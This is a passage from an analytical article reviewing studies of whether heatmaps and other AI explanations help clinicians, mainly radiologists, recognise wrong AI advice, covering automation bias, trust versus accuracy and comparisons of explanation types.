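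Because all the advice was correct, a doctor who accepted it without looking at the film would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish doctors who understood the film better from doctors who were more willing to agree. The marks also always pointed to the disease, whereas Grad-CAM maps often miss it, so the result is better evidence for software that outlines lesions accurately than for attribution methods.

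Other reports of benefit have weaker designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they always saw the heatmaps on their second look, so familiarity with the images could explain both improvements. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested four radiologists from the researchers' own institute on 200 images already cropped to a breast lesion, so it could not show whether explanations help radiologists find lesions.

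### When the advice is wrong

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians' decisions much worse even without a heatmap. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on ten practice cases, then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

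| Radiologists' experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns cover different mammograms, so harder cases could explain some of the gap. The flawless practice round may also have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms for which the AI gave bad advice. A heatmap that helped them recognise bad advice could therefore prevent many errors.

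In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps could do this. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital inpatients in the United States. Each clinician worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI assessed whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations, which were heatmaps on the chest X-rays, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

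Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to use a shortcut. One of these models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. A heatmap ought to be most useful in this situation, because it shows the model's real and obviously bad reason for its prediction.

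Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. With the accurate model, their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. With the biased models, it fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps. Healthcare Dive reports that adding heatmaps reduced that drop by only 2.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study does not rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps, but clinicians who saw them with the biased models were still well below their unaided accuracy.

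One reason, according to Jabbour, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. To reject a prediction because the map highlights bone, a hospital doctor must realise that the highlighted patch shows what the model relied on, not where the disease is, and that bone is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Someone in a hurry might conclude only that the AI has found something on the X-ray. These clinicians also saw only a few cases from each model, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Because the experiment used written cases and bias that the researchers had introduced deliberately, the 11-point fall does not predict how much harm a hospital's own software would do.

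A study of radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also comment on them, had similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers and gave each three examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder region, drawn from a pool of 21. Participants gave an opinion, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and could revise their opinion, and later saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The model had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong, nor among students when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Every participant saw both the heatmap and the diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse with the diagnosis alone.

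### The Milan study

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with an AI's recommended category, and then with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists, who saw the altered advice before making a decision in some cases and after a first reading in the rest. The table shows how often they followed it.

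| | AI without heatmap | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Human-first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

On the cases the researchers left unaltered, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so the heatmaps do not seem to have worked by making the radiologists ignore the AI altogether.

The strength of the result depends on which heatmap accompanied the altered advice. If the researchers changed the category but kept the original heatmap, the mismatch may have revealed the error, as it can in any study with staged errors. If they computed a new heatmap for the altered category, the result would be more impressive. AuntMinnieEurope does not report which they did, so a committee that wants to rely on the study should first ask the researchers.

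The order of the sessions is another problem. The heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and worked with an AI that was wrong on at least 30% of cases. They may have become more wary or remembered some of the mammograms, despite the gap of a month. Varying the order between radiologists would have dealt with this.

The reported statistics are also hard to reconcile with the counts in the table. The researchers report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) for following the altered advice in AI-first cases. The odds are the number of times the radiologists followed the advice divided by the number of times they did not, so a ratio below 1 favours the heatmaps. The counts give a ratio of 0.38, and even if all 360 readings were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.23 to 0.62. The published interval should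 be wider than that, because the same six people made repeated readings, but it is narrower. The researchers may have fitted their statistical model to more data than these readings.

The study had only six radiologists, two at each level of experience, so one or two careful readers could have a large influence on the results. The least experienced pair followed altered AI-first advice in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them, or about 25 and 12 times out of 60. Some of these matches probably had nothing to do with the AI, because choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement and a radiologist might have chosen the altered category anyway. Pesapane and colleagues present the experiment as showing that reliance on bad advice can change, not as estimating how often it occurs in screening.

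The table also casts some doubt on the popular safeguard of reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice. The radiologists followed the altered advice almost as often when they read the mammogram first (33.9%) as when they saw the AI first (36.1%). The researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading and a written record of it. That would let a hospital see afterwards what the AI changed, but these figures give little reason to expect it to prevent many errors.

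### When the AI misses the disease

All the errors above came with a prediction or category that the reader could question, but when detection software misses a cancer, it leaves the area unmarked. A team at the University of Nottingham led by Adnan Taib and Yan Chen measured how these misses affect readers in a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that outlines suspicious areas and scores each one. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed.

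On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI. This drop of 32 percentage points, which some headlines misreported as "32 percent", means that readers missed almost half of the cancers they would have found unaided.

Missing marks seem to make readers search less thoroughly. When the researchers tracked readers' eyes on these 14 cases, the readers paused to look at 0.44 places per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to the undetected lesions. But a fall of about 6% seems too small to explain all the missed cancers. Readers may also have looked at some of them and decided not to report them because the AI had left the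 area unmarked.

The tool's false alarms did no such harm. On 14 mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI, so they sent fewer healthy women for further tests. This may have happened because the marks came with scores, and a low score can reassure readers that an area they would have reported is harmless. For example, six of the ten readers flagged one normal mammogram unaided, but only two did when the AI outlined three areas on it with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100.

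The study was small and used one vendor's product and readers with little experience of AI. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, but this is not its normal error rate because the researchers chose the mix of cases. Readers always used the AI in the second round, but practice would normally improve a second reading, so it is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity. The outlines came from a detection tool and were not attribution heatmaps, and no readers saw the scores without the outlines.

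The problem still applies to heatmaps. Software that shows a patch only for positive results leaves a missed pneumothorax unmarked. Software that shows a rescaled map for every film always puts its strongest colour somewhere, quite possibly away from the pneumothorax. Neither design shows the radiologist that the model processed a rim of air and gave it no weight.

Suppose the AI misses ten of 100 cancers, and the radiologists' sensitivity on those ten falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Nottingham. They then miss about three more cancers. To make up for that, their sensitivity on the other 90 has to rise by about 3.6 percentage points. An accurate product may well achieve that, but a heatmap that makes the marked cancers more convincing doesn't help radiologists find the ten unmarked ones.

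### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared responses to wrong advice with and without heatmaps produced their errors in different ways.

| Study | Where the wrong advice came from | What the heatmap showed | Effect of adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The model's own mistakes on three scans | The model's map for its own prediction | One more right answer in 89 readings |
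| Jabbour and colleagues | Models trained to use a shortcut | Features irrelevant to the diagnosis | 2.3 points of accuracy regained, not significant |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Researchers moved the AI's category by one step | A Grad-CAM map, possibly for the original category | Radiologists followed the advice half as often |

If the Milan maps belonged to the original categories, the table shows protection only where the heatmap could conflict with the advice beside it. Radiologists are good at seeing that a category does not fit a lesion, and a heatmap that draws their eye to the lesion makes the mismatch easier to spot. When a model makes its own mistake, the prediction and the map come from the same computation and are more likely to agree. If this explanation is right, the protection seen in Milan would shrink or disappear with real errors. The explanation remains a guess until someone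 establishes which maps the radiologists saw.

The task may matter as much as the type of error. A heatmap shows the reader where to look, which is useful only if the reader didn't already know. A neurosurgeon can usually see a glioma without help, and the hard part is judging its grade. Heart failure and pneumonia can both cloud the same part of the lung, so highlighting that area does little to show which one the patient has. For an emergency doctor reading an unfamiliar film, the hard part is finding the abnormality, and a correct mark solves that problem. This difference would explain why Gaube and colleagues found a benefit that Jin and colleagues did not. It also fits the view that heatmaps are easier to defend for finding lesions than for checking predictions.

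It is harder to tell whether heatmaps protect specialists more than other clinicians. They may, because specialists can judge whether the highlighted feature supports the diagnosis, and the breast radiologists in Milan did better with heatmaps than the hospital clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested. But within the Milan group, the rate of following bad advice fell most with heatmaps among the least experienced radiologists, by 21.7 percentage points. Among the most experienced, it fell from 30.0% to about one case in six. This comparison can't settle the question, because the least experienced group had only two radiologists, and they followed bad advice more often without heatmaps, so they had more room to improve.

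Apart from the heatmaps, the studies also differ in how much reason readers had to trust the AI. The neurosurgeons had little reason to doubt it, because they saw its performance figures before they started and it was then right on 22 of their 25 scans. The Milan radiologists worked with an AI whose advice the researchers had altered on 60 of 200 mammograms, and they had a whole session to discover that it was unreliable before they saw any heatmaps. Readers may use a heatmap to look for the AI's mistakes if they already suspect it, but see only confirmation if they trust it.

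Researchers could test the first explanation by repeating the Milan experiment with three groups of radiologists. One group would see the altered categories with the original maps, another would see them with maps computed for the altered categories, and a third would see them without maps. All three groups would also read mammograms on which the model had made its own mistakes. If only the original maps helped the radiologists, and only on the altered cases, the benefit would come from the way the researchers staged the errors. If the maps also helped with the model's own mistakes, hospitals would have a much better reason to show heatmaps to clinicians.

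## Separating trust from accuracy

Clinicians can trust a system more, and feel they understand it better, without making better decisions. A satisfaction survey therefore can't show whether heatmaps improve decisions. In such a survey, clinicians rate how clear and useful the heatmaps are and how much they trust the system. These surveys are much easier to run than reader studies, the ratings are usually good, and a vendor may offer them as evidence that the heatmaps work.

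### Good ratings, little evidence on safety

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, covered 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that reads medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers gave 31 studies a high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in their design could have distorted the results. The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions.

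| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reviewers describe the 24 positive results for trust as increases, but some may only be high ratings. Twenty of the reviewed studies were purely descriptive, so clinicians rated explanations without comparing them with anything. In the largest survey of clinicians, for example, 97 people rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust, but this does not show that they would have trusted the AI less without the maps.

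The row for diagnostic decisions looks almost as good as the row for trust, but it mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of the AI itself. The reviewers list Jin and colleagues' study of neurosurgeons among the positive results, although nearly all of the neurosurgeons' improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than the heatmap.

Six studies of safety are too few to estimate how often explanations protect clinicians from errors. Both positive results came from the same research group, which had designed its explanations to make clinicians stop and weigh the evidence, so they aren't evidence that an ordinary heatmap protects clinicians too.

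The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers graded each study on five criteria, then adjusted the grade for sample size. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high risk, however well it was designed, and one with 10 to 19 could be rated moderate risk at best. The reviewers admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The grades and the counts of study designs each add up to 52 studies instead of 51, probably because of a small bookkeeping error.

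A more serious problem is that the largest study tested 118 people without medical expertise. The reviewers call it the most rigorous of all and count its participants among their 861 "clinicians". They also used an AI tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help screen papers and extract data. People checked the included studies, but the reviewers acknowledge that the tool's answers may have influenced their interpretation.

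Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found a similar dependence on self-reports in a wider field. Of the 140 studies they reviewed, 57 measured trust, some in more than one way. Forty-one used clinicians' own ratings, 17 used observed behaviour (such as how often clinicians overrode the AI), and only six compared trust with the AI's accuracy. Strong and colleagues warn against treating higher stated trust as evidence of appropriate reliance. They add that researchers have measured trust in too many ways for anyone to say how far it diverges from behaviour, or in which direction.

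### Clinicians trust an AI that agrees with them

Before their 2025 study of students and qualified radiographers, Rainey, Bond and colleagues studied 12 British radiographers whose job includes writing diagnostic reports. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each radiographer diagnosed 18 X-ray examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder and marked any abnormality. They then saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 5, and rated it again after seeing the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal.

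Radiographers trusted the system more when its heatmap more closely matched the places they had marked. Their trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heatmap (rank correlation 0.58) than with agreement with the verdict (0.37). On images where radiographers saw an abnormality, they agreed fully with the heatmap 22% of the time and not at all 46% of the time. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study. The heatmaps may therefore have lowered their trust in a system whose verdicts they mostly shared.

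It is unclear how much trust the system deserved, because the test images had no independent diagnoses and the researchers used the radiographers' majority view instead. On the six examinations that all 12 radiographers read, agreement among them was only fair (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation with the heatmap is also hard to check. The researchers say they excluded responses in which a radiographer saw no abnormality, leaving 144 responses, but they report the correlation for 645.

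An expert who is usually right can reasonably trust a system that usually agrees with them, but this trust is unreliable on the films where the expert needs help. If a radiologist and the model both mistake a skin fold for a collapsed lung, a heatmap that highlights the fold will strengthen the radiologist's trust in a wrong result. If the radiologist overlooks a thin rim of air and the heatmap correctly highlights it, the radiologist may trust the system less. A plausible heatmap raises trust in the model's predictions whether or not they are right, and whether or not the heatmap is faithful.

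Trust fell in only one of the review's studies, and that study fits this account. Ten radiologists who looked at attribution maps of prostate MRI scans trusted the AI less because the maps located lesions poorly.

Stated trust was also unrelated to whether the reporting radiographers said they would change their minds. However, they said they would in only two of 216 responses and might in another 35, so there was little variation for trust to predict.

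### Faster agreement without a change in ratings

An explanation can change clinicians' decisions without changing what they say about it. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could then accept, edit or reject. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds of explanation.

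| | Box on the film | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Physician right when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes did significantly better than those who did not. When it was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance.

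The researchers also calculated what they called "simple trust", which is how closely the physician's answer matched the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. If two physicians accept the same advice completely, one after 20 seconds and the other after 25, they score 5% and 4% per second. Physicians scored significantly higher with boxes than with typical examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, so a survey of those opinions alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

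The measure cannot separate trust from reading speed. Looking at a box takes a moment, whereas using a typical example means comparing two films, so a physician might agree sooner with a box even after checking the advice just as carefully. The experiment also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it does not show that boxes make physicians more likely to follow wrong advice than they would be with the advice alone.

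### What physicians look at when the advice is unsafe

If explanations help clinicians catch bad advice, clinicians should look at them more closely when the advice is bad. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care physicians, who wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians first chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an invented AI recommendation, either safe or unsafe, and could change their doses. Four explanations appeared on the same screen as the recommendation.

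The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its recommendation was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Looks at the explanations rose from an average of 75 to 94, but the study was too small to distinguish this increase from chance. A real increase of a quarter would matter, so the result doesn't prove that the physicians ignored the explanations when they needed them most.

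The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each one. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to an explanation that showed examples from the training data, yet they looked at it more than any other relative to the space it took up on the screen. They may have found it confusing, so neither long looks nor high ratings prove that an explanation helps.

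*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a very similar simulation, possibly the same one. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but not every time, and a colleague persuaded a minority to follow unsafe advice. Physicians did not look at the explanations any more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

Both reports concern drug doses. In radiology, a radiologist can hardly avoid looking at a patch drawn on the film, so it is more useful to ask whether the patch makes them examine the anatomy underneath. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, which deals with chest X-rays, argues that neither stated trust nor the final decision can show whether users went back to check the image.

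### More detail and less understanding

An explanation can also make decisions worse without lowering trust. The review describes an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) in which 28 clinicians assessed breast images, first with the AI's confidence score, then with a map of the tumour's location, and finally with a more detailed map that included confidence information. As the detail increased, the clinicians found the explanations harder to understand, and their diagnoses were less accurate than with the simplest version. Their stated trust did not change significantly, so measuring trust alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

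The fall in accuracy may not be due entirely to the maps. In what appears to be an earlier version of the study, from 2024, every participant went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed.

Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are not reliable either. In another study in the review, Wysocki and colleagues (2025) compared how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six types of AI output with how well they thought they did. Their comprehension varied with the type of output, and they often overestimated it. The reviewers conclude that self-reports "systematically overestimate" both comprehension and clinical benefit. The two studies they cite, this one and Nagendran and colleagues' work on gaze, do not support so strong a claim, but they are a good reason to test understanding directly.

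A hospital can test whether radiologists understand an AI's heatmaps by asking a few factual questions. Does a redder patch than on the previous film mean that disease is more likely? (It usually doesn't, because the software rescales the colours for each film.) Does the patch show where the disease is, or which pixels raised the score? If no patch appears, has the AI ruled the disease out? A radiologist who rates the heatmaps as very clear but gets these questions wrong is likely to misuse them.

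Surveys can show whether staff find a display slow, cluttered or irritating, which matters because a heatmap can't help clinicians who don't look at it. But clinicians filling in a survey usually don't know which of the AI's outputs were wrong, so their answers can't show whether the heatmaps helped them catch the errors.

### Following the advice anyway

Clinicians can clearly prefer some explanations over others and still follow most of the AI's recommendations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared explanations of a model that predicts whether patients need hospital admission. According to the review, the ten clinicians in the study preferred SHAP in 58% of cases and followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time.

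The review describes the second figure, 86%, in two ways. In one place, it seems to cover only cases that the researchers chose because the AI was wrong. If so, clinicians accepted nearly all of those wrong predictions, and no explanation prevented this. Elsewhere, the figure covers the AI's predictions in general, which would be much less alarming. If the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, clinicians could reach 86% by accepting all 80 right predictions and six wrong ones, or by accepting all 20 wrong predictions and 66 right ones. Anyone citing the figure as evidence of automation bias should first check the original study to see which cases it covers.

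Two other experiments in the review are easier to interpret. In one, explanations made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, but no better at telling which were right. In the other, which covered 2,760 mammogram decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical information about the lesion. The reviewers left this experiment out of their 51 studies because its researchers had made the explanations by hand. The main exception is still the Milan radiologists, who followed altered advice half as often when they saw heatmaps.

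### Dermatologists and melanoma

The best case for explanations that improve both trust and accuracy comes from a German-led group working on melanoma. Their AI names the visual features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and outlines where it found them. The researchers trained it on dermatologists' written explanations, so its output resembles a colleague's reasoning more than a heatmap does.

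In the group's first study, published in 2024, dermatologists reported more trust and confidence with these explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Their accuracy was also slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A survey alone would have made the explanations look successful, even though it was unclear whether they improved accuracy.

In the second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists did this first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed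 the same.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the second study succeeded where the first had not. The new AI was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on test images compared with 81% before. It showed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the earlier version had shown all of them, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, whereas participants in the first study had to rate their trust and confidence too. Without trust ratings, the second study can't show whether trust rose together with accuracy.

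The gain is small, at less than half an image per dermatologist, and the study's design means that something other than the explanations may have caused it. Everyone saw the same images in the same order, and the explanations always came in the second round. The researchers cite evidence that dermatologists remember such images poorly, but accept that the first round may have influenced the second. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site with a dedicated eye tracker, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

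The dermatologists may also have done better because they agreed with the AI more often. In the 753 readings with reported eye-movement data, they agreed with it 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. If an AI is right more often than its users, they can become more accurate by deferring to it, even if they are no better at recognising its mistakes. The main results do not separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so they do not show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

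Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, both with and without explanations. This suggests they did not accept its diagnoses automatically, although difficult images could have caused both the extra looking and the disagreement.

### When more trust is an improvement

Gaining accuracy by deferring to the AI is not necessarily bad. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use a system, and others in which they relied on one too much. If clinicians ignore an AI that is usually right when they disagree with it, more trust will improve their decisions.

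Suppose a hospital collects 100 chest X-rays on which its radiologists and the AI initially disagree about whether there is a pneumothorax. One side must be right each time, and later CT scans show which. The table shows how many final diagnoses are correct, depending on how often the radiologists switch to the AI's answer.

| How the radiologists respond | AI right on 70 of the 100 films | AI right on 30 of the 100 films |
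|---|---|---|
| They switch on 20% of films, whether or not the AI is right | 38 | 62 |
| They switch on 60% of films, whether or not the AI is right | 54 | 46 |
| They switch on 80% of films where the AI is right and 20% where it is wrong | 80 | 80 |

A heatmap that raises the switching rate from 20% to 60% adds 16 correct diagnoses in the first hospital and removes 16 in the second. Radiologists in both hospitals would report the same increase in trust. Only a heatmap that helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones, as in the last row, improves decisions in both hospitals.

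A hospital that wants its staff to trust the AI more should first find out whether the staff or the AI is right more often when they disagree. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it includes the easy films on which everyone agrees. The hospital should also count missed cases and false alarms separately, since an untreated pneumothorax usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

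If radiologists' trust turns out to be too low, the hospital can show them the results from their own disagreements with the AI and tell them how many errors to expect, rather than defaulting to heatmaps. Strong and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing within the expected range. Radiologists who know the expected error rate have less reason to abandon the AI after one bad miss. If its accuracy later falls, for instance after a change of scanner, updated results will give them a reason to trust it less, whereas the heatmaps may look as convincing as before.

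## Comparing heatmaps with other kinds of explanation

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what it was about those parts that mattered. The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours complained about this. Developers have tried to address it by showing similar past cases, altered images, named clinical signs, arguments for and against a diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. Clinicians need more effort to use these explanations than to use a heatmap, and few experiments have directly compared them with heatmaps.

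### What each alternative asks of the user

To find similar past cases, the software uses an embedding, a list of numbers that the classifier computes for each image on the way to its score. It looks for stored images with embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a new film's embedding was (3, 4). Its similarity to a stored film at (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and its similarity to one at (4, −3) is 0, so the software would show the film at (4, 3). The radiologist then has to decide whether the two films are alike in a way that matters. Because the similarity is calculated from the classifier's own numbers, the films may match mainly because both show a chest drain. Such a match would help an auditor, but a busy radiologist might notice only that the earlier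 patient had a pneumothorax.

The software's choice of cases can also be one-sided. Suppose that, among the ten stored films most similar to a film with a skin fold, six show a pneumothorax and four show only a fold. If the software predicts a pneumothorax and shows three films that match its prediction, the radiologist sees three pneumothoraces and no folds. Telling the radiologist that six of the ten films show a pneumothorax would be more honest.

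A counterfactual shows what would have changed the model's output. In the earlier fever-and-cough example, SHAP credited each symptom with 30 points, whereas a counterfactual shows that the score would be 0 without the cough. That 0 is the model's actual output for the changed input, so the user doesn't have to trust an approximation. With images, the user has to spot the difference between the original and the redrawn version and know whether it matters medically. Specialists auditing a model have time for this. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) combined generative AI with dermatologists' expertise to audit classifiers that distinguish melanomas from lookalikes.

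Explanations based on concepts name signs that clinicians already use. In the simplest design, the model first scores each sign and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. For a pneumothorax, it might use

score = 0.6 × visible lung edge + 0.3 × no lung markings beyond it + 0.1 × shifted heart

If it rates these signs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.79. A radiologist who recognises the supposed lung edge as a skin fold can set that sign to 0, which lowers the score to 0.25. The formula accurately describes the last step, but nobody can see how the model arrived at 0.9 for the lung edge, and a chest drain may have contributed. In other designs, a separate procedure names the signs after the diagnosis, so the explanation of even the last step may be wrong.

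An explanation can also set out the arguments for and against several diagnoses, which is closer to what patients and doctors ask for. But the user has to weigh the arguments and remember that the right diagnosis may not be listed. Written reasons for a single diagnosis are easier to follow, but the user has to check each statement against the image. They also take time to read. In an experiment with radiologists, described below, step-by-step reasons averaged 189 words per case, which would take most people more than half a minute to read.

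### Four displays for lay people

The largest direct comparison is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The researchers recruited 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence
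- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images that had the predicted diagnosis
- the prediction with reasons written by the language model GPT-4V

They also compared the human-first and AI-first orders. AI-first participants reconsidered each answer afterwards with the AI's output hidden.

Each lay participant decided whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12, close to its normal accuracy. Participants were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

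| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published article in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which gives the same figures for written reasons, rounded to 13% and 21%.

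Every explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Written reasons performed best overall because the AI was right on five images out of six, and a less accurate AI could reverse that ranking.

The heatmap made almost no difference. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 8.6 + 14.6 = 23.2 points with the prediction alone, 24.8 with Grad-CAM and 34.5 with written reasons. Only the increase with written reasons was statistically significant (p = 0.032). In separate comparisons with the prediction alone, written reasons did not significantly raise accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.183) or lower it when the AI was wrong (p = 0.108). The study is therefore better evidence that written reasons make lay people more inclined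 to follow an AI than of the exact size of the benefit or harm.

Written reasons persuaded lay people even when the reasons were poor. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written reasons raised lay people's accuracy about 11 points more than heatmaps did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

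The average gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. With the AI's help, lay people got 11.1 points better at recognising harmless moles but only 0.5 points better at recognising melanomas, and the gain for melanomas could easily be chance.

### Physicians with little room to fall

The physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, they typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the AI's prediction alone, 21.6 with Grad-CAM added, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons.

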